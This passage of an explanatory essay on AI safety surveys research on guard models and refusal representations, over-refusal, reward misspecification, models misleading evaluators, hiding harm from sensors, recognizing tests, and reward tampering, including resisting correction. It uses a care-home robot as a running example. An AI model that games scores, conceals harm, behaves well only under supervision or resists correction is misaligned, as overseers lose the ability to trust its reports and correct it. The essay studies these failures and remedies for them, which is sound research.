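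Feng and colleagues partly repaired the guards without retraining them. They used examples of the failure to identify internal components that contributed to it, then switched those components off (between 0.7% and 8.6% of the total, depending on the guard). Across seven guards, the average share of harmful responses that a refusal phrase could disguise fell from 16.39% to 3.44%, and performance on unaltered responses stayed about the same. The repair worked less well on GuardReasoner-1B, where the share was still 11.70%.

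The repair also helps classify the failure. A small adjustment was enough, which by Shah and colleagues' test of capability implies that most of these guards could already recognize the harmful content and that the refusal phrase interfered with their use of that ability.

Developers can miss such weaknesses if they test guards only on public collections of prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared guards' accuracy on public prompts and on 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 33.8%, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's fell by only 6.5 percentage points. Young suggests that some guards may have seen the public prompts in training. The new prompts may also have been harder, and the sample was small, so the difference between the two guards matters more than the exact size of the drop.

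### Recognizing harm and refusing it

An assistant with refusal training has to recognize that a request is harmful and then decline it. If it answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, either step could have failed. Researchers cannot tell which from the reply alone, so they have looked at the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each *token* (a word or piece of a word).

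In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied three chat models released in 2023 and 2024, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token before the reply. A few formatting tokens, which mark the end of the user's turn, separate the two.

Activations at the end of the instruction mainly reflected whether the request was harmful, while activations just before the reply mainly reflected whether the model would refuse. The most informative evidence came from prompts that the models handled wrongly. When a model refused a harmless prompt, its activations at the end of the instruction mostly resembled those for other harmless prompts, but just before the reply they resembled those for harmful prompts that the model refused. Harmful prompts that a model accepted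 showed the opposite pattern.

Zhao and colleagues used these groups to calculate two *directions*, each the difference between the average activations of two groups. The harmfulness direction runs from harmless to harmful prompts, and the refusal direction runs from accepted to refused prompts. Adding either direction to a model's activations could make it refuse harmless requests, so this result alone did not show that the directions had different roles.

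A second experiment separated the effects of the harmfulness and refusal directions. The researchers followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". When the request was harmless, so that "No" was the right answer, adding the harmfulness direction pushed the model toward "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". The harmfulness direction therefore affected the model's judgment of the request, while the refusal direction mostly affected its tendency to refuse.

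Later work found a similar separation between harmfulness and refusal using other methods and models. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, broke down the activations of two chat models into many simpler features. They found distinct sets of features for harm and refusal, and the harm features influenced the refusal features. *HARC* (2026) examined Llama-3.1-8B layer by layer, where layers are the successive stages of a model's computation. The harmfulness and refusal directions were closely aligned in the middle layers and furthest apart in the late ones. The same structure appeared across five model families.

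### What over-refusal shows

*Over-refusal* is the refusal of harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill the lights in a room. The model apparently has the information it needs to make the right decision but refuses anyway. Zhao and colleagues found that the activations for refused harmless prompts grouped them with harmless requests. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) likewise found that the activations for such prompts overlapped with those for prompts that the model answered. These results suggest that the cause is not a capability failure, such as not understanding that lights cannot be hurt.

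Refusals seem to depend partly on alarming words. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) measured how often models stopped refusing harmful prompts when researchers replaced some of the words. The substitution removed 19.5% of refusals in the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model and 7.6% in the 27-billion-parameter one. A guard model classified very few additional responses as harmful, so the lost refusals did not necessarily mean more harmful help.

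But harm can influence refusal more than wording does. In a pre-registered experiment on one small model, *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found that the model refused every harmful request without alarming words and 59% of harmless requests that contained them. Refusal training can evidently teach a model to respond to both harm and certain vocabulary. If most training examples with alarming words are harmful, the feedback does little to discourage the model from refusing harmless requests that contain those words.

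Models also make the reverse error and accept harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues found that many of these requests still produced activations typical of harmful requests. They then trained the models on up to 400 examples of compliance with harmful instructions. The models began to accept other harmful instructions, but the training had much less effect on their activations at the end of the instruction, which remained typical of harmful requests.

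*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) argues that when models answer harmful requests in languages with little training text, they recognize the harm but fail to decline. If so, strengthening the link between recognizing harm and declining may be a more direct remedy than teaching the model more of the language.

### Filters that read activations

If a model's activations show that a request is harmful even when the model answers it, developers could use them to filter requests. Zhao and colleagues built such a filter, Latent Guard, which classifies a prompt by whether its activations are closer to the average for harmful prompts or the average for harmless ones. It correctly classified 78.5% to 100% of the harmless prompts that the three models tested had refused. Of the harmful prompts that the models had accepted, it correctly classified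 93.9% for Llama 2, 59.3% for Llama 3 and 54.6% for Qwen2. The last two figures are much too low for a filter that has to catch the harmful prompts a model fails to refuse.

Latent Guard is a kind of *probe*, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Other probes have looked far more accurate, but mainly on familiar data. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven language models to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. The probes were over 98% accurate on unseen prompts from the datasets used in training, but the accuracy of many fell sharply on new datasets. A probe on Llama-3.1-70B was 99.4% accurate on familiar data but recognized just 0.5% of the harmful prompts in one unfamiliar collection.

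Wang and colleagues then investigated what the probes had learned. On familiar data, a simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate, and usually above 95%, so high accuracy on those datasets didn't require any understanding of harm.

In a further test, a language model rewrote the harmful prompts to make them harmless while keeping their grammatical form, for example by changing a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes recognized only 8% to 37% of the rewritten prompts as harmless. When the same harmless content was paraphrased into a different form, they recognized 82.7% to 100%. The probes had largely learned how the requests in the harmful datasets were phrased. They also misclassified as harmful 40% to 80% of a separate set of harmless prompts that contained alarming words.

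These results seem to conflict with the finding that activations distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that sound alarming. One reason may be that Wang and colleagues mainly used the last layer, while Zhao and colleagues averaged over all layers at a carefully chosen token. But the harmfulness direction has a similar weakness. The harmful and harmless prompts used to find it came from different collections, so it may combine a representation of harm with a representation of how people phrase harmful test questions. The experiment with the "Certainly" or "No" question shows that the direction affects a model's judgment of harm, but it doesn't rule out that the direction also represents other things.

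The problem persists with much more varied training data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, including harmful requests, attempts to get around a model's safety training, and *prompt injections*, which are instructions an attacker hides in material an AI system will read. Fomin, who works at the security vendor Zenity, tested probes the usual way, on unseen prompts from the same datasets used in training. He also ran a stricter test that left one whole dataset out of training at a time and tested the probe on it.

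For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 with the usual method and 0.912 with the stricter one. Across four language models, the gap between the two methods ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. A separate classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, using the activations. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five contained only harmless ones, so identifying any of these datasets was enough to label the prompt.

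Fomin does not claim that the probes failed because they had learned to recognize datasets. Removing 14 internal features that seemed to be shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features supplied much the same information. Seven standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on the source of their data also failed to close the gap. One of them removed the activations that best identified the dataset and made the probe slightly worse, which suggests that information about the source partly overlaps with information about danger.

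### From conversation to action

Refusal training often takes place in conversation, where a model can do harm only through the text it writes. An agent built on the same language model can also send emails, delete files or operate equipment through software tools. A model that refuses to describe a harmful act will not necessarily refuse to carry it out.

Refusal depends partly on the format of a conversation. Zhao and colleagues found that Llama 3 refused 96% of harmful instructions in its normal chat format but only 58.9% when they altered the formatting around the user's message. Two other models also refused less often. Much of what an agent reads, such as web pages, documents and the results of its own actions, does not look like a user's message in a chat. The experiment involved no tools, so it doesn't show how agents would behave, but it is a reason to test them separately.

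Guards designed for conversation are also poorly suited to agents. According to Fomin, two common ones, PromptGuard 2 and Llama Guard, cannot process descriptions of an agent's tools, so he could not test them on attacks against tool-using agents. Llama-3.1-8B, prompted to act as a judge, detected 21.5% of those attacks. A probe on the same model detected 98.9% of the attacks in a dataset the probe had not been trained on, but a probe on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none of them. These figures cover instructions hidden in an agent's data, not the refusal of harmful orders from the user.

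Actions raise a further difficulty because the harm may depend on the circumstances rather than the wording of the request. Suppose a manager asks the care-home robot to lock the garden door at nine every evening. A guard would be right to pass this harmless request, but if a resident is still outside on a cold night, locking the door could kill her. A filter trained on labeled requests can't detect this danger from the request alone, so the robot can avoid the harm only if it checks who is in the garden and takes that into account.

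### Judging the answer instead of the request

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it described a new way of training its models to handle dangerous subjects, which it calls *safe completions*. Earlier training had focused on whether to comply with a request or refuse it. The new method focuses on whether the model's answer is safe, and rewards the model for being as helpful as it can within that limit.

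Judging the model's answers instead of users' requests addresses the problem that a user's intention can't be observed directly. A cleaner who wants to avoid an accident and someone who wants to cause one might both ask which household products are dangerous to mix. Training that rewards the correct choice between compliance and refusal has to assign the same label to both requests. If training judges the answer instead, the model can learn to warn against the mixture and explain what to do after an accidental exposure, without giving details that would help someone produce toxic gas deliberately. The model should then be less likely to refuse because of an alarming word in the request.

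The score still depends on who or what judges the answers. If developers used a guard model with the same shortcut as WildGuard-7B, an answer that contained both an apology and harmful instructions could earn a high score, and training would reinforce that combination. The assistant would then be learning from a misspecified signal, even if the guard had learned its shortcut from correct labels.

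## Lowering the count by hiding harm

A system that can influence where harm happens can lower the count of recorded harm without altering any instrument, which is a separate problem. Suppose the care home has working floor sensors in the lounge, dining room and corridors, but none in the conservatory or the guest rooms. The robot has time either to help residents walk or to steer them to the rooms without sensors, where a fall enters the log only if a member of staff reports it.

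| Policy | Falls a month | Recording probability | Recorded falls a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help residents walk | 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Steer residents to rooms without sensors | 10 | 0.3 | 3.0 |

The robot loses one point for each recorded fall, so the second policy scores higher even though it results in six more falls a month. Steering cuts the recording probability to a third of its usual value, while helping cuts the number of falls only to four-tenths of its usual value. Helping would score higher if steering left the recording probability above 0.36, or if the robot were skilled enough to cut falls to three a month, of which 2.7 would be recorded.

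A robot with time for both policies would score best, with 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 recorded falls. Residents would fall no more often than under good care alone, but someone who fell in the conservatory might lie there longer before anyone found her.

### When a lower count means less harm

If the recording probability is the same positive number q for every action the system can take, the recorded-harm formula implies that, for any two actions a and b,

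> E[R | a] − E[R | b] = q × (E[H | a] − E[H | b])

Both differences have the same sign, so a lower expected count always means less expected harm, as in the building with screwed-down sensors. Even a home that records only one fall in five meets this condition, as long as no available action changes that fraction. If there are several kinds of harm, all of them must be recorded with the same probability. Otherwise the robot could gain by replacing falls, which the sensors detect, with pressure sores, which they don't.

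Designers who know only a range for the recording probability can still draw some conclusions. Suppose it always lies between q_min and q_max, and two policies have expected counts R₁ and R₂. The first policy causes at most R₁/q_min harmful events, and the second causes at least R₂/q_max. The first is therefore certain to cause less harm if

> R₁/R₂ < q_min/q_max

In the care home the range is 0.3 to 0.9, so the expected count must drop by more than two-thirds to show that there were fewer falls. Without the robot, the log gains nine entries a month (10 × 0.9). Steering reduces this to three, a two-thirds drop with no change in the number of falls. If the range were 0.8 to 0.9, any drop of more than about 11% in the expected count would mean fewer falls.

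Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, use the term *incorrect scope* for a proxy that measures the right thing over a restricted domain. Better sensors in the lounge would not fix this, because the falls happen elsewhere. The designers might instead give the robot a small reward for every hour that residents spend in rooms with sensors. But in the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), even a small reward for an intermediate step can make it optimal for an agent to stay at that step and never go on to the real goal. The robot might likewise keep residents in the lounge all day.

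### What happens to things nobody measures

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this kind of problem more generally. In the model, people want more of several attributes of the world, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. Each attribute has a lowest possible level. A robot raises a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. If this process settles on a final state, every attribute outside the proxy is at its lowest level, because if any were higher, the robot could sacrifice a little of it to improve one that the proxy includes.

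They give the example of a system that recommends online content. Its designers reward advertising revenue and engagement quality but leave out content diversity and community well-being. Total value rises at first, then falls as the system diverts resources from diversity and well-being.

In a recent paper, *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth re-examines the model using a two-feature example that fits the care home well. Applied to the home, x is safety in rooms with sensors and y is safety in rooms without them. The true value is x + y, neither can fall below zero, and limited resources require 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. If the home starts with x = y = 3, the total is 6. A robot that maximizes x alone ends with x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, so the total falls to 4.25. If the home starts with x = y = 2, however, the same robot raises the total from 4 to 4.25.

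Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large under a condition called *compactness*, which roughly means that no feature can change without limit while the state stays feasible and its value stays at or above a given level. Neth argues that this condition is too weak, because the large loss follows only if some neglected feature can fall far enough. In the second starting position, for example, the floor at zero prevents any loss. Neth also argues that the condition is too strong, because it rules out every measure of value that has a worst possible level, although proxies can fail under those measures too.

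Neth proposes two other conditions:

- *Minimal Balance* holds if every best achievable state keeps at least one unmeasured feature above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then misses the best outcome.
- *Actual Balance* holds if some unmeasured feature is above its minimum now, and every achievable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present. Maximizing the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than if the robot had done nothing.

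Actual Balance is plausible for a care home, because a perfectly safe lounge would hardly make up for guest rooms that were as dangerous as possible. The condition also suggests limiting how dangerous the unmeasured rooms can get. Grab rails and a fixed number of staff would protect residents there however the robot spent its time.

These results describe the long run and assume that the neglected features have no weight in the proxy. Even a little weight can make a large difference. Suppose staff reports give y a third of the weight of x in the example above. The robot then scores highest at x ≈ 3.91 and y ≈ 2.32, for a total of 6.23, which is better than either starting point and not far below the maximum of 6.64. This shows why a patchy record of the neglected rooms is much better than none. The exact figures depend on the shape of the resource limit, and the example doesn't let the robot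 move residents from one room to another.

### Learned in training or triggered by a new opportunity

Steering residents away from sensors can result from a misspecified signal or from goal misgeneralization. If the training home has a conservatory without sensors, the signal rewards the robot for taking residents there. If every room in training has sensors, a robot that learned the goal "fewer alarms" can start steering only after it moves to a home with a conservatory that lacks them.

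Designers can look in the training data for cases where the signal rewarded the robot for hiding harm, for instance by comparing the log with medical examinations of the residents. If the robot starts hiding harm only after the move, the training data will contain no trace of it, so the designers would have to test whether the robot hides harm when given the opportunity.

A robot can learn to hide falls without intending to deceive anyone. The training algorithm compares scores, so it favors a policy with 3.0 recorded falls over one with 3.6. The resulting policy may just be "walk toward the conservatory after lunch", with no representation of sensors, staff or what anyone believes. A more capable robot might work out that nobody will hear about falls in the conservatory and walk there for that reason. The two robots could produce identical logs and injure the same number of people, but if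 the home installed a sensor in the conservatory, the second would be more likely to find another place where falls go unrecorded.

### The absent supervisor

The main experiments on hiding have used games, written answers and computer programs. None involved injured people, so they apply to care homes only by analogy.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes the simplest example, a game in which an agent on a small grid earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point per step. The short route crosses a yellow tile. The agent loses 30 points for crossing it, but only when a supervisor is present, which is the case in half of the episodes. The agent can tell whether the supervisor is there. A second score, hidden from the agent, represents what the designers want and subtracts the 30 points whether or not the supervisor is present.

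In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the long route earns 41 points on both scores, while an unsupervised crossing earns 47 on the visible score but only 17 on the hidden one. The averages for three policies follow from these figures.

| Policy | Average visible score | Average hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the long route | 41 | 41 |
| Always cross the tile | 32 | 17 |
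| Cross only when unsupervised | 44 | 29 |

Training on the visible score therefore favors an agent that behaves well only under supervision. The training signal is misspecified because it covers the unsupervised episodes but scores them wrongly. Leike and colleagues compare the problem to the scandal over diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test. They trained two kinds of agent on a set of such games. The agents learned to earn the visible reward quite well but did badly on the hidden scores. Leike and colleagues expected this because the agents were not designed to look beyond the visible reward.

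Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models a text version of the game without explaining its aims or rewards. All four models took the short route whether or not the supervisor was present. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the visible score and 13.39 on the hidden one, a gap of 14.7 points. An agent that always crosses has a gap of 15 points, because the visible score omits a 30-point penalty half the time. GPT-5-mini's gap is therefore no evidence that it noticed the supervisor's absence.

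Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models (1.5 to 14 billion parameters) on the visible score. Two of three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model reached about 25 visible and 10 hidden points, which is consistent with an agent that usually crosses the tile. The largest model reached about 40 visible and 25 hidden points, although its training stopped before it had fully settled. If the payoffs were those given above, an agent that always crossed could not average more than 32 visible points, so the largest model had probably learned to avoid the tile in many supervised episodes while still crossing it in unsupervised ones.

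Çağatan and Zhao themselves emphasize a failure to explore. The models were competent enough to find the short route immediately, and training reinforced it before they had tried the alternatives. A prompt that encouraged exploration delayed this outcome but did not prevent it.

### Evaluators who miss mistakes

When people judge a system's output, the system can make its mistakes harder to notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback has this effect. This method usually trains a *reward model* to imitate human judgments, then trains a language model to get high scores from it.

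In the first task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for this task, one based on human judgments of similar arguments and the other on users' general preferences between chatbot replies. In the second task, a model wrote computer programs and earned reward when they passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated how people check programs.

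Wen and colleagues then recruited 35 people to judge each answer within three minutes and 10 students to judge each program within ten minutes. They sampled 250 questions for each task and compared the outputs before and after training. The outputs were hardly more correct after training, but the evaluators approved them more often.

The recording probability corresponds to the share of wrong outputs that evaluators do not approve. Wen and colleagues measured this share on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

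| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs not approved, before training | Wrong outputs not approved, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 70.4% | 52.1% |

The evaluators seemed to try as hard after the model's training as before it. They used the full three minutes for the answers both times, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. Wen and colleagues found that the trained model defended wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Its wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote.

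A later re-examination by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on how much these figures reveal about ordinary training. They found that the training code had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models did not see the passages, so they could reward an argument for sounding right without being able to check it.

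Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full passages, and correctness rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but withheld the information that the original code had left out, correctness stayed close to chance. It did not fall as the reward rose, so the missing information may not explain the whole difference from the original result. They found that the code had also truncated about a third of the programming problems, but they did not retrain the programming model or repeat the human evaluations. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that this experiment shows how strong the effect normally is.

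This result fits the two-policy calculation. A model that cannot find the right answer can improve its score only by making wrong answers more convincing. Once it has the information to answer correctly, it can earn more reward by doing so. Likewise, a care-home robot that lacks the skill to prevent falls may earn more reward by hiding them than by trying to prevent them.

### Hidden reasoning and recognized tests

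Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can read it for signs of misconduct. If developers also penalize bad reasoning during training, a model may learn to hide it. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a model trained this way on programming tasks learned to stop stating its intention to cheat but often went on cheating. The penalty applied to reasoning that a monitor could recognize as bad, so the model could avoid it either by behaving better or by leaving out the incriminating words. Similarly, penalizing a robot for writing "nobody will see a fall in the conservatory" might remove the sentence from its notes without changing where it takes residents.

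Safety tests can also miss hidden harm. In the supervisor game, an agent that crosses the tile only when unsupervised earns 41 points in every supervised episode, the same as an agent that never crosses. A test with a visible supervisor could not distinguish the two, however many episodes it included. For the same reason, a model that recognizes when it is being tested can pass without being safe in use.

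Language models can sometimes recognize tests. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published by Apollo Research and OpenAI in September 2025, studied models trained to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions. The training made covert actions much rarer, but the models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test. The researchers found evidence that this belief reduced covert actions, so some of the improvement might disappear in real use. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and warned that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

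A model can recognize a test without wanting to deceive its testers. It may have learned that certain prompts call for caution, just as the agent on the grid may have learned one route for each kind of episode. Either way, developers cannot assume that good behavior in a recognizable test will continue elsewhere.

### Independent records and audits

The obvious reply is that the care home should find out about more of the falls. Suppose that, besides the log, it adds a check that catches a fraction p of the falls the log misses, whatever the robot does. The expected counts become

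> helping: 4 × (0.9 + 0.1p)  steering: 10 × (0.3 + 0.7p)

Helping has the lower count when p exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. A check that finds one in five of the missing falls would raise the counts to 3.68 for helping and 4.4 for steering. A check can therefore reverse the robot's incentive even if it fails to find most of the hidden harm.

Random inspections have a similar effect. Leike and colleagues suggest that a supervisor who inspects at random could give the agent a constant incentive to behave as though someone were watching. With the payoffs above, an agent that could not tell whether a supervisor was present would earn an average of 47 − 30s visible points by crossing, where s is the chance of supervision. The long route earns 41, so it scores higher whenever s is above 20%.

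Inspections can restore the condition under which a lower count always means less harm. Suppose inspectors choose a random fifth of all days, discover every fall on those days, and deduct five points for each. If the robot cannot predict the days, its expected penalty equals the true number of falls, wherever they happen. Rarer inspections would cost less but make the penalty noisier. If inspectors chose one day in a hundred and deducted a hundred points per fall, about 90% of months with ten falls on different days would bring no penalty, and the robot would have little to learn from.

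All these calculations require an audit that the robot cannot influence or predict. If inspectors arrive in uniform, or only on weekdays, the robot can learn to behave differently when they are there. Inspectors who rely on the robot's own account may be misled, like the evaluators who approved convincing wrong answers. Hospital records are more independent, because a broken hip usually leads to treatment wherever the fall happened. But they miss most bruises, and fractures are too rare to provide frequent feedback.

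The home could also change what it measures, such as by moving a few sensors between rooms. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in their model, updating the proxy in the right way can lead to the best achievable state. Neth objects that their method requires people to measure every feature in principle and to know how much each one matters at the time, although proxies are useful mainly because people can't do this.

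Neth considers a less demanding strategy of switching the system off when things start to get worse. The managers would need only a reliable sense of whether residents were becoming safer, not an exact count. But some harm appears late, and falls can become more frequent for other reasons, such as a flu outbreak, so the managers might wrongly blame or excuse the robot.

Audits also cover only the harms that the auditors look for. Inspectors who found every fall would still not record the strength that residents lose if the robot keeps them seated.

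## Tampering with the measurements

A robot that steers residents to the conservatory leaves the sensors as it found them. It could instead change a sensor, a report or the program that turns them into a reward. *Measurement tampering* means changing the measurements so that they show a good outcome that did not occur. To show how it can arise, the robot's diagram needs separate nodes for the sensor and the scoring program:

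> action → fall → sensor reading → reward
>
> action → sensor → sensor reading → reward
>
> action → scoring program → reward

Only the first path passes through the fall. Along the other two, the robot can raise its reward without making anyone safer.

Whether the robot scores better by tampering depends partly on how far ahead training counts points. Suppose the robot needs a month to find a way into the scoring program and neglects the residents meanwhile. They fall ten times, and the log gains nine entries, which lose the robot 9 points. From then on the altered program reports no falls, so the robot loses no more points. A robot that steadies residents loses 3.6 points every month. It loses 7.2 points over two months, which is less than the tampering robot loses, but 10.8 over three months, which is more.

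Once the robot has altered the program, its reward no longer depends on falls, so it has no further incentive to steady anyone. Tampering could therefore be worse than hiding falls, because the robot that steered residents to the conservatory still lost points for the falls that staff reported.

### The scoring program and its inputs

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, by Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna, distinguishes two kinds of reward tampering. *Reward function tampering* changes the scoring program itself or the human feedback that trains it. A robot does this if it rewrites the line of code that subtracts points, or if it persuades a nurse to label sliding out of a chair as not a fall. *Input tampering* leaves the program intact but gives it false information about the world, for example by parking a trolley on a sensor.

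The line between tampering and legitimate influence depends on what the designers assumed. The designers may want the scoring program to change when a nurse corrects it, so Everitt and colleagues count a change as tampering only if it breaks the conditions under which the designers expected the program to match their intentions. Steering residents to rooms without sensors exploits a gap in the score without changing any instrument or breaking any of those conditions. Everitt and colleagues treat such gaps as a separate problem.

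An agent has less to gain from input tampering if it relies on the same instruments as the scoring program. If the robot could detect falls only through the floor sensors, muffling them would leave it unable to find residents who needed help, whereas a robot with its own camera could still find them.

### Judging plans by the current program

Let R(sₜ; θₜ) be the reward that the program in force at time t, θₜ, gives to the state of the world sₜ. A standard agent maximizes the sum of these rewards, so it can gain by changing θ. Under *current-reward-function optimization*, an agent making a decision at time k instead evaluates every future state with the program it has now:

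> standard: Σ R(sₜ; θₜ)  current program: Σ R(sₜ; θₖ)

When the robot evaluates rewriting the program, it predicts ten falls a month and scores them by the current rules, which gives −9. Steadying residents scores −3.6. The rewritten program would report no falls, but the robot does not use that report in the calculation.

This creates a new problem when the managers want to correct the program. If the robot expects a correction to change its later behavior, it may protect the current program, because it would otherwise go on to pursue something that today's program does not reward. Designers can instead make the robot plan as though it would follow today's program forever, even though it will follow whatever program is in force at the time. It then has no reason to resist a correction or to cause one.

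Everitt and colleagues compare the designs in a small grid game. The user wants diamonds in a goal area, but the program at first rewards rocks. The agent corrects the program by walking past the user, and can also change what the program rewards by walking over certain tiles.

| Design | What an optimal agent does |
|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | Makes both objects earn reward, then collects both |
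| Current program, anticipates changes | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Current program, ignores changes | Neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, and collects diamonds |
| Learns directly what the user wants | Visits the user early if it knows her to be trustworthy, then collects diamonds |

The third design suits managers who expect to make corrections, but it gives the robot no reason to protect a program that is already right. An earlier analysis, *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), notes that agents that ignore such changes may damage themselves, while those that anticipate them may resist modification.

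Both versions also need the program to be *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. Suppose the home displays the robot's score in the office and sends extra nurses when the score drops. The robot might then have a reason to alter the program, even though it judges the results by today's rules, because the displayed score affects what the nurses do.

The last design in the table treats the user's feedback as evidence about a fixed fact, which is what she wants. The robot cannot change that fact by corrupting the evidence. But the designers must specify how feedback relates to her wishes, and a mistake in that specification could lead the robot to dismiss a valid correction. Everitt and colleagues also warn that an agent seeking information might interrogate its user forcefully.

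### Rewards based on what the agent believes

Judging plans by the current program does not prevent input tampering. If the robot plans to cover a sensor, the current program will receive readings of a quiet floor and score the plan well. One remedy is to compute the reward from the agent's *belief state*, its internal summary of what it has observed and done. If that summary includes covering the sensor, it should still reflect that a resident may be lying on the floor, and the program can penalize the robot accordingly.

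This works only if the program can interpret the belief state correctly, which is similar to the problem of the diamond in the vault. The robot's observations must also reveal falls at least sometimes, or its beliefs may never represent them. Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable belief-based reward can exist under certain conditions, but they do not give a general way to build one.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) implements a version of the current-objective idea in an agent that treats each surprising new experience as a possible change to its values. The agent makes two copies of itself and trains one with the experience and one without. It then predicts how each copy would behave, scores that behavior with its current estimate of reward, and discards the experience if learning from it lowers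 the score.

If the estimate is never off by more than ε, an accepted experience can make the forecast policy at most 2ε worse than its alternative. The worst case occurs when the estimate is ε too high for one policy and ε too low for the other, and ε is not guaranteed to be small.

Opryshko and colleagues tested the method in four grid games and three simulated control tasks. In one control task, a four-legged robot could earn a false bonus by hitting the ground hard while moving fast. The bonus imitated the effect of an overloaded motion sensor. The ordinary agents exploited such bonuses, while the modified agents performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward.

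But the agents needed initial data free of such exploits. For the control tasks, random movements were enough because they rarely triggered the bonus. For the grid games, the researchers built safe versions where the exploits were impossible. A care home would likewise need records from a period when it was sure the robot had not tampered with the measurements.

One grid game shows that input tampering needs separate treatment. The agent's task is to water tomatoes, but if it steps into a bucket, every square looks like a watered tomato. Opryshko and colleagues supplied the method with a model of the world without this illusion, which it used to score its plans. A care-home robot would have to learn such a model from sensors that it might already have covered.

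### Feedback on a different action

Another design separates the action an agent takes from the action it gets feedback on. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) have the agent draw two actions independently from the same policy. The agent carries out one and asks a supervisor about the other, the *query*. Training makes the queried action more or less likely depending on the supervisor's approval. If the action carried out corrupts the feedback, it changes the score of an unrelated query.

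Suppose the supervisor's approval is 1 for steadying a resident and 0 for altering the score, and altering the score adds 10 to the next feedback. The robot currently chooses each action half the time.

| | Steadying a resident | Altering the score |
|---|---|---|
| True approval | 1 | 0 |
| Average recorded approval, standard feedback | 1 | 10 |
| Average recorded approval, decoupled feedback | 6 | 5 |

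With standard feedback, altering the score looks nine points better than steadying. Decoupled feedback preserves steadying's one-point advantage because the corruption adds an average of five points to each action.

The general argument has the same structure. Let a be the action taken, k the query, δ(s, k) the true approval and c the corruption. The average update to the policy is

> E[(δ(s, k) + c) ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c] × E[∇ log π(k | s)]

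Here ∇ log π(k | s) is the change in parameters that makes the query more likely. Its average is zero because the probabilities of all actions must still add to one, so the last term disappears. The corruption can make individual updates noisier, but it does not change their average direction.

This derivation assumes that corruption adds the same amount regardless of the query. A robot could violate this assumption by altering the program to give high marks specifically to such alterations. Uesato and colleagues call these actions *self-aggrandizing* and acknowledge that their assumption is too strong for many real settings. They also assume that the supervisor's approval accurately reflects the long-term consequences of each action.

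Uesato and colleagues tested the design in REALab, a three-dimensional simulation from Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020). The agent collects apples, and the simulation stores its feedback as the distance between two movable blocks. The agent can change the feedback it receives by pushing or carrying a block. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

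| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained with the true reward | 6% | 14.8 |

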